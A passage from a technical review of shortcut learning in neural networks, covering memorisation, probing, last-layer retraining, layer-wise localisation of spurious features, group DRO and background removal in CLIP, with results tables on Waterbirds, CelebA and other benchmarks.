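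The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a misleading cue for toxicity. Like Just Train Twice, Correct-n-Contrast uses a first network to find likely exceptions, then trains a second.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
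| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 68.0% | 68.8% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Reflected loss | 81.1% | 75.9% | 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Squared penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs. The researchers used group labels in a validation set to choose each method's settings. When they chose settings without those labels, all four losses still beat the other methods on all three datasets, while Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments.

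The comparison makes margin control look better than it should on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice originally reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on that dataset, well above any figure in the column. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing. This fits their account, but the same settings could also affect accuracy in other ways.

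Equal margins do not guarantee that a network has learned the intended feature. In the previous section, a linear model with a small animal input gave all 100 training photographs the same margin by memorising the exceptions, and it still mislabelled a new cow on sand. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-margin solution is not unique when a model has more parameters than examples, as the networks in their experiments do. The kernel study *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* similarly found that the squared penalty left a preference for the larger clusters. Margin control also does not help when the shortcut has no exceptions, because a pixel that marks every photograph of a category can give them all the same margin.

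### A way out of learning the intended feature

The theories so far explain the problem by how hard different solutions are to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) focus instead on memorisation. They trained a linear model on data with an intended feature and a shortcut five times as large, which matched the label in 90% of examples.

When the inputs contained only the shortcut and the intended feature, the model learned the shortcut first. Continued errors on the exceptions eventually shifted weight to the intended feature, so the model also did well on new exceptions. When the researchers added random inputs that differed from example to example, the model used them to fit the exceptions. This removed the errors that would have shifted weight to the intended feature. Their theorem shows that, in the limit of large training sets, the model gives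 new examples the correct label without the random inputs and the shortcut's label with them.

Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation does not always cause failure by itself, but does when combined with memorisation. This holds for their model, where the intended feature is enough to predict the label. It is too strong as a general rule, because the small models of Sagawa and colleagues could not memorise all the exceptions and still failed on them when trained without weighting. Preventing memorisation leaves the errors on exceptions in place, but a model must also be able to reduce those errors by using the intended feature, without making too many more errors elsewhere.

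Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, relies on predictions for examples that a network has not seen. Two networks each train on half of the data, and each then predicts the labels of the other half. They have not memorised those examples, so their predictions reveal the shortcut. After adjusting the predicted probabilities $\bar p$ to match how often each prediction is right, the researchers add their logarithms to the scores $f$ of a new network during training:

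$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(f(x) + \log \bar p(x)\right)_y$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the correct label.

Suppose the held-out predictions for the collection of 100 photographs give a probability of 0.95 to whichever animal the ground suggests. The new network starts with scores of zero, so its error is 0.05 on the ordinary photographs and 0.95 on the exceptions. As in the XOR model with a constant minority share, the two groups' errors cancel for the misleading cue and add up for the intended feature. The network gains nothing by learning the ground again, because the added term already accounts for it. The pull towards the intended feature is 0.095, compared with only $0.01\times 0.95 = 0.0095$ towards memorising any single exception.

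| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | New method, average | New method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

These results again used group labels to select the final model. Without those labels, the gains on the first three datasets remained, but worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 68.1%, barely above the 67.2% from ordinary training. Two competing methods did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 90.5% and 90.4%.

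Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much including each Waterbirds image in the training set affected the network's prediction for that image. After ordinary training, the effect was larger for the minority groups. After the new method, it was lower and about equal for all groups. This result would be expected if the method reduces memorisation, but it would also occur if the network had learned to recognise birds, since it would then classify the minority images correctly without having seen them. The measurement cannot show which change caused the other.

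### The case for memorising rare examples

Memorisation protects shortcuts, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that suppressing it would often make a network less accurate. Real categories consist of many subpopulations, such as species of bird or ways of photographing them. Their frequencies are long-tailed, with a few common and a great many rare. A training set will contain just one example of many of these rare subpopulations.

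Suppose the training set has $n$ examples. For every subpopulation that makes up $1/n$ of the data, let there be 100 outlier subpopulations that make up only $0.01/n$ each. A subpopulation of the first kind appears exactly once with a probability of about 0.37, and each outlier does so with a probability of about 0.01. Among the examples that appear once, the two kinds therefore occur in a ratio of about 0.37 to 0.99, so only 27% are worth much. Nothing in a single example reveals which kind it is. A learner that memorises all of them gains on average

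$$0.27\times\frac1n + 0.73\times\frac{0.01}{n} \approx \frac{0.28}{n}$$

in accuracy per example, compared with one that always gets such cases wrong. Most of what it memorises is useless, but it has to take the useless examples to get the useful ones.

Feldman derives the exact loss for any distribution of frequencies. In one calculation, $n = 50{,}000$ examples come from 50,000 subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and failing to fit one adds at least $0.47/n$ to the loss. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while the best possible learner has an error of about 15%. Memorising a wrong label can also be sensible if the example is alone in its subpopulation and its label is still the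 most likely guess. It does harm when many correctly labelled examples from the same subpopulation are available.

The argument uses a particular definition. The memorisation of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

A high memorisation value means that the network could not predict the example's label from the rest of the data. What the network learned from the example may still be useful elsewhere. In Feldman's model, memorising a label helps because the network can apply it to other members of the same subpopulation. In the shortcut models, nothing learned from the random inputs carries over to other examples, so "memorisation" means partly different things in the two literatures.

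### Measuring the benefit

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by estimating this quantity for every training example. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, because removing examples one at a time would have taken millions of training runs. For each example, they then compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. The same comparison on test images showed how much each training example influenced the networks' predictions for each test image.

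About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled or ambiguous.

The more specific prediction is that a single rare training example helps the network classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the network had memorised the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

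| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The small number of pairs in MNIST also fits the theory, because its handwritten digits vary little and each class has many examples.

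Part of the benefit is an artefact of how people assembled the datasets. When the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were smaller, and those pairs mostly showed similar but separate scenes. The experiment also removes the examples altogether, so it measures the value of having them in the training set, not whether a network does better by memorising them than by learning from them in some other way.

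*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), evidence from both images and language supports the theory, but it is unclear how far the theoretical settings that make memorisation necessary apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the defence, suggesting that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them.

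### Rare kinds and exceptions to a shortcut

Feldman's argument applies when the rest of the training set does not reveal an example's label. If a collection contains only one photograph of a cow breed that resembles no other, a network has to memorise its label to recognise the breed later. A familiar cow on sand should not need memorising, because the photographs of cows on grass already contain the information needed to recognise it. It has a high memorisation score only because the network relied on the grass in those photographs. Memorising its label then removes the remaining training error, which could otherwise have pushed the network to stop relying on grass.

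A training algorithm cannot always distinguish the two cases, so blunt limits on memorisation are risky. Feldman and Zhang warn that such limits will disproportionately harm under-represented subpopulations, which are often the groups people hope to help by removing a shortcut. Discarding majority examples may also remove the only photograph of a rare breed. Memorisation-aware training keeps every example, but it would also raise the loss on a rare breed that the held-out networks could not recognise, whether or not a shortcut was involved.

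A memorised image's effect on accuracy for other images can help show whether the network has learned a useful feature or an incidental detail. Suppose a network has memorised a photograph of a rare breed of cow on a beach. If training on the photograph improves accuracy on other cows of that breed, the network has learned something about the breed. If it improves accuracy only on that photograph, the network has probably stored an incidental detail, such as a piece of driftwood, and will still rely on the sand to classify new cows on beaches.

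## Whether the intended feature is learned but unused

When a network mislabels a cow on a beach, the error does not show whether the network has learned to recognise cows. It may never have encoded the cow's features, it may encode them in its inner layers but give them too little weight in the answer, or it may have encoded them earlier and lost them during training. The right fix depends on which of these happened.

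Suppose the last layer takes a weighted sum of two units and answers "cow" if the sum is positive and "camel" if it is negative. One unit gives $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and the other gives $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. With weights of 2 and 1, a cow on sand scores $-2 + 1 = -1$, so the network answers "camel". Changing the weights to 0 and 1 corrects the answer without changing either unit. If no unit responded to the animal, changing these weights could not make the network classify by animal.

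### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers usually look for unused features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the outputs of inner layers. If a probe can tell cows from camels, the layer's outputs contain information about the animal. The network may still not use that information in its answers, and it may not have learned it, since even random parameters preserve some of the information in the pixels. If the probe fails, the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to use. Distinguishing a feature that the network lost from one it never had also requires probing an earlier version of the network, not just the final one.

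The probe needs suitable training data too. If nearly all its cows stand on grass, it may learn the ground instead of the animal.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran a control that shows how misleading a probe can be. Like Shah and colleagues, they joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder image. The harder image always indicated the label, and the easy digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks misclassified every test image in their worst group. They then used balanced data to probe the last convolutional layer for the harder image. For comparison, they also probed networks that had trained only on the easy digits and so had never needed the harder image.

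| Harder image | Probe accuracy after training on easy digits only |
|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | 61.4% |

When the easy digit matched the label in every training image, the probe reached 99% accuracy on the sevens and nines, so training on the joined images had taught the network something about them. On clothing the probe did about as well as the control, so its high accuracy there is no evidence that the network had learned to recognise coats. On cars and trucks it also matched the control, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But when the easy digit was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training images, the probe beat the control on all three kinds of image, so a few exceptions were enough for the networks to encode the harder image.

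### Retraining only the last layer

If a network encodes the intended feature but underuses it, a new last layer should repair the network. Kirichenko and colleagues developed a four-step version of this repair, which they call deep feature reweighting.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Build a small balanced set by keeping every example from the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each of the others.
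3. Discard the last layer and run the balanced examples through the remaining layers, which stay fixed.
4. Train a new last layer on the resulting outputs by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes those of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeated the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The balanced examples came from the validation set, so the method needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set.

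| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The gains on the two image datasets are large for a change to one layer. Retraining the last group of convolutional layers as well reduced worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 83.0%, probably because the balanced set is too small to train so many parameters.

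The balanced examples also work better if the network has not seen them before, probably because it has already memorised the exceptions in its training set. When the balanced examples came from the original training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA.

Two further results on Waterbirds support the view that the network learns to recognise the bird even when it relies on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird had a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey images. They also found that the network's score for a complete image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-unit example.

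Networks with similar features can differ greatly in worst-group accuracy before their last layers are retrained. A Waterbirds network trained with stronger weight decay scored 24.1% on its worst group, about 50 points below the standard network. Retraining the last layer raised its score to 88.0%, within 5 points of the standard network retrained the same way.

Retraining the last layer was less successful for texture. When the last layer of a ResNet-50 was retrained on ImageNet photographs with randomised textures, the network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on such images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. The earlier layers evidently encode some shape, but retraining only the last layer cannot produce as strong a shape bias as full training.

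### The contribution of pretraining

The image networks in the table were trained on ImageNet before they were trained on the bird and celebrity datasets. ImageNet contains many birds, so the bird features could come from it rather than from the bird dataset. To separate these two sources, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how the earlier layers were trained and fitted the last layer on balanced data each time.

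| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of what the repair recovers was available before the network saw the biased images. Training on those images did little to destroy the bird features, but the experiment is poor evidence that a network learns to recognise birds while it relies on water. CelebA is better evidence because a network that started from random parameters still reached 85.0%. That network must have encoded hair colour during biased training, or at least preserved the colour information already in the pixels. Hair colour is also an easier feature than the shape of a bird.

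Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the poor result on Waterbirds without pretraining to the small training set, which has fewer than 5,000 images. Measuring how much the shortcut adds to this difficulty requires comparing networks trained on data with and without the shortcut.

### Each layer's part in a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, made that comparison and measured how much each of six blocks of layers contributed to the damage. They trained networks on clean images, in which the misleading cue was random, and on skewed versions of the same images, in which 127 of every 128 carried the cue that matched the label. They also trained mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones. They tested all the networks on clean images.

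Let $E(\text{earlier layers}, \text{last layer})$ be the test error of a network, with each part named by the data that trained it. The contributions of the earlier layers are

$$\text{encoding} = E(\text{skewed}, \text{skewed}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{skewed})$$

$$\text{forgetting} = E(\text{skewed}, \text{clean}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{clean})$$

Encoding is the damage that disappears when the earlier layers are trained on clean images and the last layer on skewed ones. If the earlier layers are instead trained on skewed images and the last layer on clean ones, the damage that remains is forgetting. Moving the split between the two groups of layers one block at a time gives each block's share of the damage.

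A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error of 2.1% after clean training on Waterbirds and 18.2% after skewed training. The table breaks down this 16.1-point increase.

| Block | Share of encoding | Share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

The last layer's share is the damage that a clean last layer can undo. "Forgetting" is a confusing name for it, because the earlier layers must still hold the information that the skewed last layer fails to use. Here the share is about 10.8 of the 16.1 points. Across the pretrained networks trained with the same optimiser and equally strong skews, it was between 67% and 88%. This agrees with the success of last-layer retraining, but some of the damage is in the earlier layers.

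The encoding column suggests that a shortcut depends on the earlier layers as well as on badly chosen weights in the last layer. When the earlier layers were clean, a last layer trained on skewed images hardly relied on the background. The earlier layers have to make the background prominent before the last layer relies on it. Correcting either the earlier layers or the last layer could therefore reduce the damage, but correcting the earlier layers was the more complete remedy in this network.

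Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise their results by saying that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. They use "shallow" loosely, since in the pretrained networks the first layer did little and encoding usually peaked in a middle or late block. The position of the peak depended on the cue, and networks encoded a small watermark earlier than the link between gender and hair colour.

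No single block accounted for the whole effect. In separate tests on Waterbirds, a single clean block removed at most about 78% of the damage. The blocks' effects also overlap, so they can't simply be added. For a ResNet-18 and the watermark, the individual encoding shares added up to 144%.

Pretraining reduced the damage to the features as well as the overall damage. Without pretraining, the ResNet-18 had an error of 7.1% after clean training on Waterbirds and 36.7% after skewed training. The last layer again accounted for about two thirds of the increase, which leaves about 10 points from the earlier layers, compared with about 5 in the pretrained network. The dataset's small size is therefore not the only obstacle to learning about birds from it, since the shortcut also makes the features worse.

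### Finding the layer where a medical shortcut appears

*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) used prediction depth to locate shortcuts in medical networks. Prediction depth is the number of layers a network needs before it settles on its final answer, and it should be lower when the network uses a simple cue.

The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a test in which Boland, Goatman and colleagues trained one network on images where a planted mark, such as a small red square, always accompanied one of two classes. They trained another network without the marks. Both networks then classified the same test images, in which the marks were equally common in both classes, and the researchers used a statistical test to compare the networks' average prediction depths. To find the layers involved,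 they also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the network relied on it.

This is consistent with the finding that no layer holds the whole effect. A red square may first become detectable in one layer, while the resulting loss of accuracy depends on how many later layers respond to it. A short prediction depth also doesn't show what happened to the signs of disease, which later layers may still encode. The survey points out that the method needs shortcut-free data for comparison and that nobody had tested it on natural cues, such as the traces of a particular hospital.

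Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh later tried to correct the inner layers directly in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They fine-tuned a teacher network on a small dataset without the misleading cue. They then trained a student network on the full biased dataset, with an extra penalty when probes on its inner layers gave different probabilities from those on the teacher's. Matching the inner layers worked significantly better than matching only the final outputs, as expected if the earlier layers help create the problem. In many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. The method still requires knowing the cue in order to assemble the small unbiased dataset.

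### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a repair that acts on the whole network, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss, group DRO aims to minimise the loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$ has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

In practice it keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss during training.

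Suppose one network, given the 100 photographs of cows and camels, always assigns a probability of 0.95 to the animal usually found on the ground shown. Its loss is 0.05 on each of the 95 ordinary photographs and 3.0 on each of the 5 exceptions, for an average of 0.20. A second network assigns the correct animal a probability of 0.8 in every photograph, so its loss is 0.22 in every group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is slightly lower for the first network. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the worst group, and by that measure the second network is much better, with 0.22 compared to 3.0.

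Using group DRO instead of training a new last layer makes sense if the earlier layers learn the intended feature well only when exceptions to the shortcut are given more weight throughout training. Results on images give little support to this assumption. The table shows worst-group accuracies compiled by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
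| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

Group DRO has a clear advantage over a new last layer only on MultiNLI, where it leads by 3 points. Unlike training a new last layer, group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) compared the features directly in a follow-up study. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO on several problems.

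Like other methods that reweight the loss, group DRO also has to work before the network memorises the exceptions.

Just Train Twice needs no group labels in the training set. It assumes that the examples its briefly trained first network gets wrong are mainly exceptions to the shortcut. The first run must therefore end after the network learns the shortcut but before it memorises the exceptions. If the intended feature is hard to recognise in some images, or some labels are wrong, the list of mistakes will include those examples too.

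The method improves on ordinary training in all four datasets, which is evidence that early mistakes contain many of the exceptions. But these results depended on using group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. Without such labels, there is no reliable way to tell whether the first run was the right length, which may be why the method sometimes did worse than ordinary training in the comparison by Puli and colleagues.

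Last-layer retraining has a similar problem, because someone has to label the groups to balance them. Qiu and colleagues (2023) reduced this need by giving extra weight to held-out examples on which the original network has a high loss. Medical datasets are harder to correct. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh note that the misleading cues in these datasets are numerous and interrelated, and that hospitals record information inconsistently. None of these methods can help if a dataset contains no exceptions to the shortcut, because there are no such examples to reweight.

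### Removing the background from CLIP's features

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, preprint, May 2026) addressed the case without exceptions, using CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model of the same kind. If the vector (list of numbers) that such a model computes for a bird on water is roughly the sum of a bird vector and a water vector, it should be possible to separate the two vectors.

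To test this, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the vector $v_{ab}$ of each composite with the vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$ of its parts:

$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Over 300,000 composites, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for similar networks trained in other ways.

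These scores are weaker evidence of additivity than they appear. The vectors of natural images occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. If any two unrelated images had a similarity of 0.7, a third image with no connection to either would score

$$\frac{2\times 0.7}{\sqrt{2+2\times 0.7}} \approx 0.76$$

Part of the difference between models could therefore come from how narrow their cones are.

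To repair the model, the researchers paste each object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors, rather than subtracting a background vector. The object's part is the same in all of them, while the backgrounds average out to something that carries no information about the class. They then train the model to give the object this average vector on any background. After that, they freeze the model and train a last layer on the biased dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with CLIP.

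| Method | 95% matching backgrounds | 100% matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, new last layer trained on biased data | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 91.3% | not tested |
| Training on the same composites with class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Training towards the average vectors | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The gain without any exceptions is large, and the comparison in the third row shows that it does not come only from training on more images. But the composites used birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds. Although the last layer was trained without waterbirds on land, the model beneath it had already trained on birds against random backgrounds. As with the ImageNet-9 networks trained on random backgrounds, the missing combinations were supplied by people who already knew that the background was the cue to make uninformative.

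Results on natural photographs are therefore more informative. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal. It rose by 30 points on a task with cars and trucks, even though the composites had included no trucks.

Another experiment tested whether the average vectors matter by replacing them with two random directions, one for each class of bird. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic images but fell as low as 11.7% on natural photographs. Training the model to give an object the same vector on every background is enough to suppress the background. Using the averages also preserves the rest of what the model has learned about objects.

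Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that the method suits only cues that occupy a separate part of the image, so it would not work for gender and hair colour in CelebA. The model also loses some of its ability to recognise backgrounds. The method needs cut-out objects, though 50 were enough to come within 3 points of the full result. Using rough rectangles instead of exact outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

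### Which state fits which setting

When the shortcut cue is a background or a person's gender, pretrained image networks mostly learn the intended feature but underuse it. Training a new last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy. CelebA networks without pretraining also mostly learn the feature but underuse it. In small networks trained only on Waterbirds, however, much of the feature is missing or too weak for a linear layer to use.

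A network is most likely to fail to encode the intended feature when it starts from random parameters, the shortcut is much simpler, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on few or no training examples. The clearest case in real networks is training on the joined images of digits and vehicles. In the XOR model, the network also barely begins to learn the intended feature while the shortcut dominates.

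It is harder to show that a network has lost the intended feature. The network that trained on marked photographs after clean ones may have kept object features that it no longer used to classify images. Hermann and Lampinen provide more direct evidence of loss, because some features in their networks were harder to decode after training than before. Memorising shuffled labels can also destroy information in the later layers, even where the true labels can still be recovered from earlier ones.

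These states can occur together in one network. In the ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, about two thirds of the damage on Waterbirds came from the last layer underusing features, and the rest came from earlier layers no longer supplying features as well as they would have after clean training.
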